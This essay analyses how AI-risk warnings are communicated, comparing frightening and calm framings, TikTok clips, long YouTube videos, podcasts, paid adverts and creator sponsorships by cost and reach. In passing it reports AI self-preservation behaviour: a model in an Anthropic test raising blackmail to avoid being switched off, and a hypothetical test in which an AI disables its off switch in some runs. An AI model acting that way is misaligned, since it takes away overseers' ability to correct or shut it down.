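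Fewer studies have tested AI messages. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common objection that talking about extinction distracts the public from present problems. However, the experiments didn't test films or measure whether people took action. Nobody seems to have compared frightening, hopeful and calm versions of the same AI warning.

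### One claim written three ways

The Grok episode shows how the choice looks in practice. A communicator who wants to use it in a short video could begin with bare alarm:

"Elon Musk's chatbot started praising Hitler, and the company that built it didn't know why. Companies are now giving systems like this control of far more than a chat window."

This version takes about ten seconds to read aloud and, if the climate result applies to AI, is the one people are most likely to share. Everything in it is true, but it doesn't give listeners anything to do, and it leaves out the engineer's mistake, so some of them will assume that Grok turned on its makers by itself.

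The second version keeps the alarm and adds a request:

"Ask your representative to back a law that makes AI companies report failures like this one. It takes two minutes, and the office counts how many people ask."

The request is for a single, easy act, the kind that fear seems best at prompting. The communicator is honest about response efficacy in the last sentence, promising only that someone will notice the email. But the communicator now needs a real bill to support, and people who dislike the bill may also reject the warning.

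The third version is a calm statement of uncertainty:

"In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot accidentally received the wrong instructions. For several hours it posted replies praising Hitler, as well as some condemning him. Researchers disagree about what this means for more powerful systems."

An expert would trust this version most, and it is the only one that explains what happened, but it would probably hold fewer viewers. Its tone can also mislead people, because "researchers disagree" sounds like a reason to wait. A soothing delivery hides the speaker's view if they think the danger is grave.

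The second version seems the best default for a campaign if it also says that an engineer's mistake triggered Grok's behavior. That addition would take three seconds and correct the worst misunderstanding. The third version is better for policymakers or researchers because they are likely to check the details and remember who left them out.

### When alarm becomes hopelessness

Some people who accept the risk still think certain warnings do harm. One commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* liked the AI 2027 video and agreed that stories convey urgency well, but afterwards felt dread and a sense that "there's nothing I can do". The commenter compared the video to climate campaigns that say everyone will be dead by 2030, and thought the feeling would be worse for YouTube's younger viewers, many of whom won't finish college until after 2027.

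That last point is especially awkward for 80,000 Hours, which exists to help people choose careers, because a student who takes the date literally would conclude that there is no time left to have one. Even the scenario's better ending concentrates power to an unprecedented degree, so viewers who want something to hope for have to look outside the story.

The experiments on fear can't answer this objection, because they measured whether messages persuaded people, not whether people were all right afterwards. A warning could succeed by Tannenbaum's measure and still leave a teenager sleeping badly. Most experiments also frighten people only once, whereas someone who clicks on one AI disaster video will soon see more on their home page. Another commenter had been avoiding AI 2027 for the sake of their mental health, but said that Floyd's manner and the video's style helped them through the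 dark parts, so communicators can cover a frightening subject without presenting it in a frightening way.

Communicators who think the odds are bad can't honestly promise a happy ending, but they can separate how likely a disaster is from whether people could still prevent it, which disaster stories tend to merge. A doctor can tell a patient that an illness is usually fatal and that treatment improves the odds. This is easier to do with AI than with an asteroid, because people are building AI and could decide to stop or slow down. 80,000 Hours' *If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* (2025), the newsletter that introduced the second video, takes this approach, telling readers that things are not on track, "but it doesn't have to be that way", and giving examples of people who are pressing AI companies to change.

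It is hard to find a response that is both feasible and worth recommending. After two videos, the team said it wanted viewers to do something but wasn't sure what. The action it did offer caused an argument. One commenter followed the links under the AI 2027 video to 80,000 Hours' job board and found that three of the top five listings were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build the technology the video warns about. 80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't list jobs that advance AI capabilities at those companies, and tries to list only those that contribute meaningfully to safety. Another commenter thought even safety jobs there mostly help the companies look responsible.

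A viewer who has just watched a video in which humanity dies might find that list of jobs confusing. For its third video, the team built a new page that sorts visitors by whether they want more context, more skills or a list of opportunities. A commenter still asked for places to donate and a way to meet other people, and a frightened student could do either this week.

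## Choosing between short clips, long videos and podcasts

AI in Context needed about 11 weeks to make its video about a Grok incident. Someone who cuts interviews into clips could have posted about it the next morning, but would have had no room to explain what a system prompt is. A communicator choosing a format weighs cost and speed against who will watch and how much of the argument will fit. Several AI safety channels have published enough figures for a rough estimate of these tradeoffs.

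### Trazzi's daily clips

In August 2025 Trazzi asked donors for $2,000 a week to post one to three clips a day until the end of the year. He described the work on Manifund's *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel to Reach Tens of Millions* as five or six hours a day of going through podcasts for the best moments, then two or three hours of editing, captioning and uploading.

He forecast 6.5 to 10 million views over 20 weeks, and the clips got 5 million across TikTok and YouTube in the first four. That works out at $1.60 per thousand views, compared with the $5 to $15 he gives as the price of TikTok adverts. His Manifund profile has no later progress report on the clips, so it isn't clear whether the pace held.

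Abramovitch thought $100,000 a year was too much to pay for reposting clips, and was fairly confident that students or people in poorer countries could do it four or five times as cost-effectively. Spartz replied that the work is highly skilled, and that a video 10% better than its rivals may get ten times as many views. One clip, in which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicts what AI will do within a year or two, got 1.2 million of the 2.6 million views in the first two weeks, though that could be luck as easily as skill.

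Trazzi gave more detail on the Schmidt clip in the comments under Abramovitch's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the post that ranked the channels. The clip had 1.4 million views on TikTok by then. He reported that 15.5% of viewers, or 217,000, watched to the end, and that about 11,000 followed his account. He calculated that 5% of finishers followed, assuming that all the new followers had finished the clip, but some may have followed without finishing. He also says that only 10% of viewers were still watching at the end, which would mean 140,000 finishers and a rate of nearly 8%. The share of all viewers who followed, 0.8%, avoids both problems. AI in Context's AI 2027 video gained 2.2 subscribers per 100 views, so the clip gained followers at about a third of that rate.

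Six of his ten most successful clips ran for more than a minute, including four that ran for more than two. These longer clips accounted for most of the watch time. Clips of 10 to 20 seconds rarely spread.

Trazzi had told donors that TikTok would reach younger people whom long YouTube videos don't reach and who might go on to work in AI safety. A month later, his figures showed that 88% of his audience was over 25 and 61% was over 35. That weakens his original case, but voters in their forties may be a better audience for a campaign about a bill.

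The most-watched clips also contained little about AI risk. In his funding request, Trazzi listed a clip with 600,000 views in which Sam Altman explained that ChatGPT conversations might not stay private in a lawsuit. A clip about an Anthropic model resorting to blackmail in a test had 176,000 views, and one about AI rapidly automating its own development had 55,000. A commenter pointed out that some of the most-watched clips barely touched on AI safety and that none had a call to action. Trazzi planned to draw people in with the broad clips and present the argument in later ones.

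### How much a scrolling viewer takes in

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that short clips convey much of the argument. He pictured someone scrolling idly, watching part of a clip and moving on. He thought even a viewer who became interested would take a while to stop scrolling and pay proper attention. He struggled to imagine anything on TikTok deserving the fidelity score of 0.9 that Trazzi had given his own clips.

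Trazzi answered that most of his watch time came from people who watched a whole clip. But 82% of the Schmidt clip's viewers had stopped watching by the halfway point, which partly supports Nanda.

Trazzi then agreed that 0.9 was far too high and halved it to 0.45, because Abramovitch had given Cognitive Revolution's podcast 0.5 and Trazzi didn't want to claim that a clip conveys more per minute than a podcast. This was mostly a change of scale, since he still rates a minute of his clips at nine-tenths of a minute of that podcast. His rating has some merit, because viewers hear the speaker's own words and a good editor picks the clearest two minutes of the interview. But viewers miss the interviewer's next question and any later qualification. Asking a few hundred viewers the next day what Schmidt predicted, and why, would be a better guide than either man's score.

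### What a long video takes to make

AI in Context works much more slowly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, the AI 2027 video took about nine weeks, enough time for Trazzi to post 63 to 189 clips. The team rests after each launch, then spends a week or more choosing a subject. Writing takes three or four weeks, filming two or three days, and editing about a month. A single round of editing can produce more than 200 comments.

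Writing is the bottleneck. Both times, the team was still changing the script at the last minute and had to refilm some parts, so it is now hiring writers. Messinger thinks powerful AI might arrive soon, and that averaging more than three months per video would be too slow.

Making the videos shorter wouldn't necessarily help. Messinger doubts that effort grows in proportion to length, because each story needs a certain amount of time to tell. She also expects a five-minute video would do badly on YouTube.

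| | Cost | Hours watched | Cost per hour watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips, June to September 2025 | $26,000 | 69,000 | $0.38 |
| AI 2027 | $160,000 | 1.4 million | $0.11 |
| MechaHitler | $174,000 | 419,000 | $0.42 |
| Trazzi's hunger strike video | $13,500 | 2,600 | $5.19 |

The clips' cost is Abramovitch's higher figure, and the hunger strike video's covers only contractors.

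The clips cost about as much per hour watched as MechaHitler and more than three times as much as AI 2027, but a failed clip is cheap. Each one costs $100 to $300 of Trazzi's time, so he can post a dozen that nobody watches and try again the following week. A failed long video costs AI in Context far more. If AI 2027 had got 50,000 views, the most the team expected, and people had still watched for nine minutes on average, each hour watched would have cost about $20.

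Trazzi's video about the hunger strike against Google DeepMind did badly by this measure, with an average view of less than two minutes, but it may have influenced the company. Friends there commented on it, and a couple of weeks later the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi considers this the video's main effect, which would mean that a handful of viewers inside one company mattered more than the other 87,000. The evidence is thin, though, because the protest itself could have prompted the remark.

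Animation can cost more, which helps explain why Rational Animations has spent $4.4 million. Trazzi estimates that top-quality animation from a studio like Rational Animations costs about $10,000 per finished minute, and simple animation about $1,000. AI 2027 cost roughly $5,000 a minute, including staff time. A cartoon about a lasting problem should stay useful for longer than a clip about this week's news, so a fair comparison would count several years of views.

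### How much of a podcast people hear

Podcasts have the most room for an argument, but few people hear all of it. Trazzi says that people watch 12% of his most popular podcasts on average, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video. For a two-hour interview, 12% is about 14 minutes, roughly three times as long as the average viewer spends on the 12-minute video. But viewers probably spend many of those 14 minutes on the opening, while the host is introducing the guest. An interviewer who wants people to hear the central argument should ask for it first.

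YouTube's figures also leave out people who listen in podcast apps. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio alone.

Spartz suggested judging formats by what advertisers pay. He said long YouTube videos earn $3 to $10 per thousand views, short videos earn 10 to 100 times less, and podcasts earn more than either. He decided against making short videos because their creators can rarely persuade viewers to buy a product, "let alone join a protest".

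Much of that gap may reflect viewing time. If a long video holds someone for nine minutes and a clip for 20 seconds, each view of the long video provides 27 times as much watching, well within Spartz's range. Advertisers may therefore value a minute of either about equally. Someone explaining AI risk may not, because a brand name fits into 20 seconds and an explanation of AI risk may need longer.

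### Betting on volume or on training

In 2026, two programmes tried to increase the number of people who could do this work. One of them, the Berkeley camp Plz Don't Kill Us, prioritised volume. Its creators had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight each day or leave the house. If all of the nearly 60 creators lasted the month, they made more than 1,700 videos.

The videos didn't have to be about AI. Transformer reports that the organizers worked hard to convince creators of this, because they wanted the creators to build audiences that trusted them. Some creators might later choose to talk about AI, and the organizers could call on others in a crisis.

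Avalon Warren, who had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion to more than 1.3 million followers, made a video about the attack on Hugging Face. This was close to the organizers' description of success. But most of the creators never had a viral video, and the most-viewed video on the programme's feed was a joke about texting an ex-boyfriend. Shortly after the camp ended, the organizers had not yet done a full review.

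One of them, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising. The only public figure for its budget seems to come from a marketing agency's blog. Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* gives a fundraising goal of $800,000 and reports that the organizers had raised about 60% of it, or $480,000. At Trazzi's price for TikTok adverts, that would buy 32 to 96 million views. To match the low end, the programme would need more than five videos as popular as NessAiver's data centre video, which passed six million views, and it would have to count views of videos unrelated to AI. This comparison leaves out anything the creators make in later years, which could matter more.

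Ronny Fernandez ran the camp with the writer and sex researcher Aella. Before it began, he defended the approach in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (Fernandez, 2026). He accepts that the videos will be less carefully reasoned than what AI safety organizations usually publish. Among the best possible videos, he argues, a creator can gain reach only by giving up some quality of reasoning. He thinks people can reasonably disagree about how much to give up, but that the best choice is very unlikely to be the most careful video with the smallest audience. He places Robert Miles and AI in Context somewhere in the middle, but thinks they still mostly reach technically minded men in their late twenties and early thirties.

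This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to every loss of rigour, but it describes only the best possible videos. A careless clip that nobody watches gives up quality for nothing, and a beginner who has to post every day will make plenty of those. Fernandez also raises an objection he doesn't fully answer. Sceptics tend to judge a cause by the average argument they hear for it, so adding many weak arguments can set it back. He finds this too clever to outweigh the simple point that people should know about the danger. But a programme designed to produce many videos by beginners would probably lower that average.

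The Frame Fellowship focused on training creators. Mox originally planned to pay 20 fellows for three months and let them work in any format. Manifund described the idea in *Find funding fast* as "something like MATS, but for TikTok creators", referring to a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The first cohort was smaller and lasted eight weeks, which the fellows consistently said was too short. Each fellow published about three pieces a week, which averaged 27,000 views each. According to Singh, many fellows' audiences grew to between 2 and 12 times their previous size, though that is easier for someone who starts with few followers.

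The second cohort runs for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, so its results aren't in yet. *Meet the Fellows* describes plans for technical explainers, street interviews and a show called *10 Humans vs AI*. Several fellows are working with safety organizations to turn their research into videos, so they at least have someone to check a script with.

Views during a programme are weak evidence of whether the training worked, especially when organizers choose people who are already good at making videos. Singh could compare Frame's fellows with the applicants who were narrowly rejected, checking a year later who was still making videos about AI and how many people watched them.

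### Formats as stages

Chen suggested that different formats suit different purposes. A video can introduce people to a subject, persuade them to act, or inform people who already work in the field. He thinks short videos are relatively better for introducing a subject and worse for the other two purposes. Trazzi goes further and treats formats as stages for a single viewer, who sees a clip, follows the account, watches something longer and eventually takes a course or changes jobs.

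Another commenter pointed out that viewers might not have to look for the next stage, because a platform will recommend more videos on the subject to someone who watches a 45-second clip.

Personal histories support repeated exposure, but not starting with short content and moving to longer. Trazzi learned about the AI 2027 scenario from a long podcast interview, then read the full text, then watched Spartz's video and later 80,000 Hours' version. He felt that each added something, but he began with one of the longest. Singh says that many people, including him, first encountered AI safety through AI in Context, Miles's videos or Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

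Clips also look like an expensive way to find viewers for long videos. If 5% of the 11,000 people who followed Trazzi after the Schmidt clip went on to watch a long video, that would be 550 people, at about $3.60 each if the clip took a full week of his pay. AI in Context spent less than two cents per view on its AI 2027 video, including production, because most of the audience came from YouTube's recommendations. Even if half of Trazzi's new followers watched a long video, each would cost about 20 times as much as a view of AI 2027. Clips make more sense if they reach people YouTube would never have recommended the long video to.

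Someone would have to track viewers rather than videos to find out whether people move from one format to the next. Trazzi planned to link from his profile to an AI safety website, and counting the clicks would be a start. A separate link for each clip would let an introductory course see which clips its applicants came from. Many people would find the course weeks later through a search, so the course should also ask on its application form what they saw first and what they watched or read after that.

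Even this wouldn't show that the clips made a difference, because people who follow an account about AI may already have been curious. A better test would promote clips in randomly chosen cities, then compare course applications and long-video viewing there with those elsewhere over the next few months. If clips lead people to other formats, the numbers should be higher in the chosen cities. If there is no difference, most viewers probably stop at the clip. If the numbers are lower in the chosen cities, the clips are putting people off, which is the danger Fernandez set aside.

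## Paying for views and paying creators

A communicator can pay YouTube to run a video as an advert instead of waiting for YouTube to recommend it, or pay an established creator to make one. Both add views, but an advert buys a few seconds of a stranger's time, while an established creator's viewers chose to watch and already trust the person talking.

### What an advert buys

Abramovitch gives a figure of about 3 cents per 15-second view on YouTube, so $3,000 buys about 100,000 views. AI in Context spent a similar amount per view (1.8 cents on AI 2027 and 6.4 cents on MechaHitler, including production), but people watched those videos for about nine minutes on average, 36 times as long.

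YouTube recommends a video to people it predicts will enjoy it, whereas an advertiser targets people by age, location and interests. Most people who see an advert were about to watch something else, so few keep watching and fewer press like. Paid views therefore probably do little to make YouTube recommend the video to others.

Trazzi raised this problem during the argument over Abramovitch's ranking. He said that some of the podcasts on the list had bought many of their views, and that anyone could check by comparing likes with views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a like rate of 0.25%, which he considered 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people had found on their own. That implies a normal rate of 5% to 10%, which is a little high, since AI 2027 got 4.1% and MechaHitler 5.8%. But even at AI 2027's rate, about 1,200 views would produce 50 likes, so the other 18,800 may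 well have come from adverts. A low rate doesn't prove that views were bought, because someone who plays a long interview while cooking won't press anything, but it is a good reason to ask the creator. According to Trazzi, some are quite open about it.

Bought views can also distort a ranking. Trazzi pointed out what Abramovitch's default assumption, that people watched a third of each video, does for a podcast that buys nearly all its views at a fixed price:

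viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × ⅓ × length) ÷ (views × price per view) = (⅓ × length) ÷ price per view

The number of views cancels out, and the podcast's quality doesn't affect the score. At 3 cents a view, an hour-long podcast would score 667 viewer-minutes per dollar before production costs, and a three-hour podcast would score 2,000. If everyone left after 15 seconds, the true figure for both would be about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar.

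Abramovitch saw nothing wrong with buying views. The money is counted in a channel's costs, as it is for Cognitive Revolution, which promotes its episodes, and some people see a video they would otherwise have missed. He thought it sensible to divide a budget between making a video and distributing it. He also argued that the price of a view isn't fixed, because adverts work badly unless organic views follow. If bought views cost 3 cents each, the average price per view falls to 2.7 cents when every 100 of them lead to 10 organic views, and to 1 cent when they lead to 200.

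Trazzi accepted this accounting for channels that report their real watch time, or whose adverts lead to many recommendations. He still thought bought viewers engage very little and rarely go on to act. Both have a point. Distribution is a legitimate cost, and a funder who pays $160,000 for a video shouldn't refuse on principle to spend another $5,000 to promote it. But reporting only a combined total is misleading, because a funder who sees 20,000 views will think the podcast has found an audience. Funders can avoid this by asking for paid and organic views separately.

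### Adverts aimed at voters

Far larger sums have gone into political advertising. On 9 February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a US campaign for AI regulation. In the institute's announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) wrote that it might spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Reporters soon treated this maximum as the budget. On the day of the launch, Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, described an "$8m advertising blitz".

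The institute was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online adverts in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a local news site. That is about 11 cents per resident. The adverts call for "commonsense safety standards" and are meant to convince state lawmakers that time to regulate is running out.

The campaign is about what AI might do to relationships, values and work. One reason to lead with those subjects is public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. One advert features a mother talking about her child's suicide, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a hostile Chinese article about who pays for public anxiety over AI. A voter moved by that advert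 may support a safety law without having heard of superintelligence. This is fine if the institute's goal is to pass the law, but the campaign's audience shouldn't then count as people who understand AI risk.

The institute doesn't seem to have published any results. It had a good opportunity to measure them because it began in only five states. It could have advertised in television markets chosen at random, left out similar ones, and surveyed both groups in January and May. Later surveys would also have picked up the effects of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. By Shor's measure, voters' concern about AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, which included most of the campaign. His figures are national, so they can't show that the adverts failed in Iowa, but they suggest that the effect of a paid campaign can look small beside that of a big news story.

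The campaign also recruits creators. Huxiu reports that People First, the public relations firm running the recruitment, is looking for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. An advertiser who hires a teacher to speak as a teacher is paying for some of the trust people place in teachers. Most safety groups that pay creators also want the trust their audiences place in them, but the groups differ a lot in how much they control what creators say.

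### Grants and free advice

A grant for a creator's own work leaves the creator with the most freedom. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator makes grants of this kind. The program's application form lists planned spending of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If the institute spent that much for a year, its 30 projects would have received about $40,000 each, a quarter of what AI 2027 cost.

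The Future of Life Institute says it might fund projects such as a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter on new safety papers, or a short series about jobs on a channel that normally covers education. It prefers creators who already have followers and will cover the subject repeatedly. Creators must disclose the support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which lets them choose the wording and placement.

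The institute's published terms include no rules about scripts, but it can influence what creators make by choosing whom to fund. In September 2026 it began to give priority to three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, emerging harms and incidents, and loss of control over advanced AI. Creators, including current grantees who hope for another grant, can see that a film about why many experts doubt the extinction argument would have poor odds of funding.

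The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Frame Fellowship required 60% of what fellows posted during its eight weeks to be about AI's impact on society, a topic broad enough to include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives creators advice instead of money. It spent about 20 hours helping the YouTuber Ego with a video by checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles, and the video got more than 4 million views in its first months. Its work with a smaller channel, IA Mania, took about 10 hours and led to a video with 25,000 views. CeSIA later asked donors for $36,000 to have one person do this work full-time for six months (about 900 hours), or $40 an hour. At that rate, its advice cost 0.02 cents per view for Ego and 80 times as much, 1.6 cents, for IA Mania.

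Because results are so uneven, any forecast depends heavily on luck. CeSIA gave the six-month project a 50% chance of more than 2 million views and a 1% chance of more than 50 million. It expected an average of 3 to 4 million, at about 1 cent per view. It estimated 4 cents per view for Kurzgesagt, an animated science channel that it believed was getting about $2 million a year from the funder Open Philanthropy. But at the median forecast of 2 million views, CeSIA's cost would be nearly 2 cents per view. Its estimate also leaves out what the creators spend making their videos.

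Some of those creators would have covered AI anyway. If Ego was one of them, CeSIA improved a video that 4 million people would have watched regardless. That could still be worth 20 hours of work. CeSIA says it steered Ego away from a message that was too gloomy and paralysing. After the video came out, TF1, France's main television channel, asked CeSIA for an internal presentation. One supporter who gave a talk at his university found that many students had seen the video and already knew the basics of AI alignment. Another supporter put the video's likes at more than 300,000, or 7.6% of views, about 30 times the rate that made Trazzi suspicious.

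CeSIA admits that it gives up significant control over the final message. IA Mania was harder to work with than Ego because the channel had favoured faster AI development, though CeSIA was fairly satisfied with the result. CeSIA expects about one video in six to fall below its standards and accepts that risk. But substandard videos could get far more than a sixth of the views, because one video can draw nearly all of them. Ego's video has had more than 99% of the views on the two that CeSIA describes. CeSIA could reduce the danger by giving most of its hours to the creators with the largest audiences.

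CeSIA neither charges nor pays the YouTubers it helps, but it considers substantial expert help a connection that viewers should know about. These YouTubers have mentioned CeSIA in their video descriptions.

### Sponsored videos and payment per post

ControlAI pays for its collaborations, and its view counts strongly support using creators' existing audiences. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science channel run by the author and YouTube star Hank Green, got 1.8 million. Together, those two videos got more than 400 times as many views as the videos on ControlAI's channel.

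The price doesn't seem to be public for either video. CeSIA, which considered sponsoring major creators but put the idea off, guessed that it would cost from €50,000 to more than €1 million. At €50,000, the SciShow episode would have cost about 3 cents per view, the same as a YouTube advert, though people probably watched the episode for much longer. At €1 million, it would have cost 56 cents per view.

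The newspaper doesn't report who approved the scripts either, but Green didn't adopt his sponsor's beliefs. He told the paper that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he added that he is a very optimistic person. He wants viewers to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

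Hank Green's viewers trust him partly because he says what he thinks, so sponsoring him can be worthwhile even though he finds ControlAI's main claim silly. A host who always agreed with sponsors would soon lose that trust. But ControlAI can't present the SciShow episode's 1.8 million views as views of a warning from Green himself. Some videos backed by safety groups don't mention extinction and instead cover how fast AI is improving or examples of strange behaviour in existing systems.

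Paying creators per post involves much smaller sums and, at least as proposed, more supervision. Singh (2025), in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, asked donors on Manifund for up to $55,000 to pay about 100 creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers each. His team would turn a research paper into a brief with talking points, visuals and hooks. Creators would present the material in their own way, and the team would check their posts for accuracy before publication.

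The fee depended on a post's views after seven days:

| Views after seven days | Fee | Cost per thousand views |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 50,000 | $100 | $20 to $2 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | $200 | $4 to $2 |
| More than 100,000 | $400 | $4, and falling as views rise |

Singh puts the cost of the lowest tier at $2 to $4 per thousand views, but this holds only for posts with at least 25,000 views. He expected the whole programme to cost about $4 to $5 per thousand. By Trazzi's figures, that is at or just under the cost of the cheapest TikTok adverts, and two and a half to three times the cost of Trazzi's own clips.

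The tiers also create odd incentives. A creator with 99,000 views on the sixth day can double their fee by getting another 1,000, and writing a more careful caption is unlikely to be the fastest way to get them. The seven-day limit favours posts that spread quickly over those people still look up a year later. Checking posts before they go up can catch false statements, but it doesn't make creators want to be accurate.

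Ten creators had already made more than 15 videos for Singh, with over a million views in total. One was titled "GPT values Trump's life at 1/3 billionth that of an American Citizen". The claim presumably comes from research that infers a model's preferences from its answers. A review should question titles like this, because the research needs explaining and anyone who scrolled past learned only the shocking number.

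Singh argues that ten creators with 50,000 followers each win more trust and engagement than one with 500,000. One of his two sources is Stack Influence, an influencer marketing company, so the claim needs independent support. He also hoped to learn which framings work by having many people cover the same paper. He would need to assign the framings at random, because if creators choose their own, a frightening video may do better because a better presenter made it.

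All of the money would have gone to creators, leaving none to pay the people checking their work. Reviewing 275 videos at an hour each would take one person nearly seven weeks. Singh's proposal also doesn't mention telling viewers about the payment, although individual creators may have told them. In early December 2025, six days before the deadline, nobody had pledged any money.

### What the Center for AI Safety offers

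The Center for AI Safety offers creators research, sponsorship and, more recently, a campaign they can join. Before starting Frame, Singh ran creator campaigns with the Center and similar groups. One of those campaigns got over 2.5 million views through five creators. He was pleased with the reach but concluded that too few people in the field could do this work.

The Center also sponsors AI safety videos, which must be labeled as sponsored, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). The Center's prices and its rules about scripts don't seem to be public.

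Team Human is a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development. Drew Spartz founded it with Mario Joos and Oliver Gilpin, and it launched on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety. According to the Center's *AISN #83*, more than 60 creators lead the campaign, including the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober, Kurzgesagt and Rebecca Zamolo. Several published videos asking their followers to sign the campaign's statement, and the Center plans to deliver the signatures to legislators in Washington and Brussels this autumn. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, but Diario TI warns that this figure doesn't equal the number of separate people or signatures.

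The campaign says nobody paid the creators to join. That can be true even if the Center paid some of them for other videos, and viewers can't easily tell which ones. An unpaid endorsement is stronger evidence of conviction when it comes from someone who turns down sponsorship than from someone who regularly accepts it. The campaign could remove the doubt by listing which members have taken money from the Center, and when.

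In its song contest, announced in September, the Center gave up almost all control of the message. It offered $25,000 in prizes for songs about life with AI, and the judges included musicians and its own experts. According to the Center for AI Safety, the $15,000 first prize went to a folk song about what people lose when machines take over making art. A song about what happens when people build something they can no longer control came third and won $3,000. The contest was open to songs on anything from falling for a chatbot to losing a job, so the winner was within the rules, and a funder who wants songs about losing control of AI has to specify that topic.

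| Arrangement | Price | Who decides the words | What viewers are told | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grant | $100,000 a month planned for all projects | The creator, within topics the institute favours | The creator must disclose the support | 30 projects funded, no total for views |
| CeSIA advice | Free to the creator, about $40 an hour to CeSIA | The creator | A mention in the video description | 4 million and 25,000 views |
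| ControlAI sponsorship | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views |
| Singh's affiliate programme | $100 to $400 per post | The creator, from a brief, with a check before posting | Not mentioned | Over 1 million views from more than 15 videos |
| Center for AI Safety sponsorship | Not reported | Not reported | A label on the video | Not reported |

### Drafting the agreement

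A funder who wants some assurance about accuracy without taking over the video has to settle a few points in writing.

Creators should usually write their own words, because viewers came for their voice and notice when it changes. The funder can supply a brief, but one with facts and sources leaves the creator freer than one that also supplies hooks. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder says she refused an offer to warn about AI that came with a finished script, and Huxiu reports that the script even specified how frightened she should look.

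Deciding who can refuse a change is harder. A workable rule is that the funder can insist on correcting a factual error if it can point to a source, and the creator can refuse anything else. For the made-up video about the off switch, the funder could require the creator to mention that the AI system disabled the switch in only 7 of 100 runs. It couldn't require the creator to call that result terrifying, or to cut an interview with a researcher who finds the test unimpressive.

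That right means little if creators lose the fee by refusing. A creator who has spent three weeks on a video and needs the money will accept nearly any edit. So the funder should pay a fixed sum when the creator delivers the video, even if the two still disagree about it. CeSIA avoids this problem because it has no fee to withhold, but that also means it can't make anyone correct a mistake.

The agreement should also cover changes to the title and thumbnail after publication, which are easy to forget. Spartz said at a Frame event that his video on an Anthropic test, in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to stay switched on, flopped at first. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A funder who had approved the script and the original title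 would have had no say in the word most people saw. Creators need to test titles quickly, so approving each one would be impractical. The two sides could instead agree on a few claims that no title may make, such as that an AI has killed someone when it has only done so in a test.

Sometimes the funder will dislike the finished video and want its name removed. The agreement shouldn't allow this, because viewers would then see a sponsored video without learning who paid for it. The funder can publish its objections instead.

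Viewers need to know who paid, whether the payer saw the script, and whether the payer could change anything. A "sponsored" label tells them at most who paid. The creator could say, "A group that campaigns on AI risk paid for this video and checked my facts. I wrote it, and they couldn't change my opinions." That takes less than ten seconds. It should be in the video itself because few viewers open a description, and near the start because people watched only about a third of each AI in Context video on average. A 20-second clip is too short for this statement, but it can show the payer's name on screen throughout.

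## Credibility, disclosure and backlash

### The offer Sabine Hossenfelder refused

Creators who dislike a sponsor's terms can refuse the money and tell their viewers about the offer. The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder did this on 5 September 2026 in a video called "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". According to Huxiu, a lobbying organization offered her a high fee to warn that AI would soon destroy humanity, but wouldn't tell her who was funding it. The organization's ready-made script specified which papers she would cite and which warnings she would repeat, and left her little room for changes.

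Huxiu reports her story second-hand, so its most striking detail, that the script dictated how frightened she should look, deserves some caution. Huxiu doesn't name the organization and says the money can't be traced any further, so this evidence can't fairly be used to blame a particular safety group. The Center for AI Safety's labelled sponsorships and the Future of Life Institute's grants are separate arrangements, and a critic who treats all three as one scheme is guessing.

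Hossenfelder also said that other people pay creators to spread optimism about technology, and that viewers never learn about most deals of either kind. She is well placed to know what offers creators receive, but less able to know how many others accept them, since creators can accept without disclosing it.

A campaign group can openly help write a script. Arthur Frost, a writer at Rational Animations, wrote the video *What if AI just keeps getting smarter* with Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, according to an EA Forum post of the same name. ControlAI then gave several rounds of extensive feedback. That may be as much influence as Hossenfelder's would-be sponsor wanted. Anyone who reads the post can see that ControlAI was involved, but far more people watch a cartoon than read a forum post about it.

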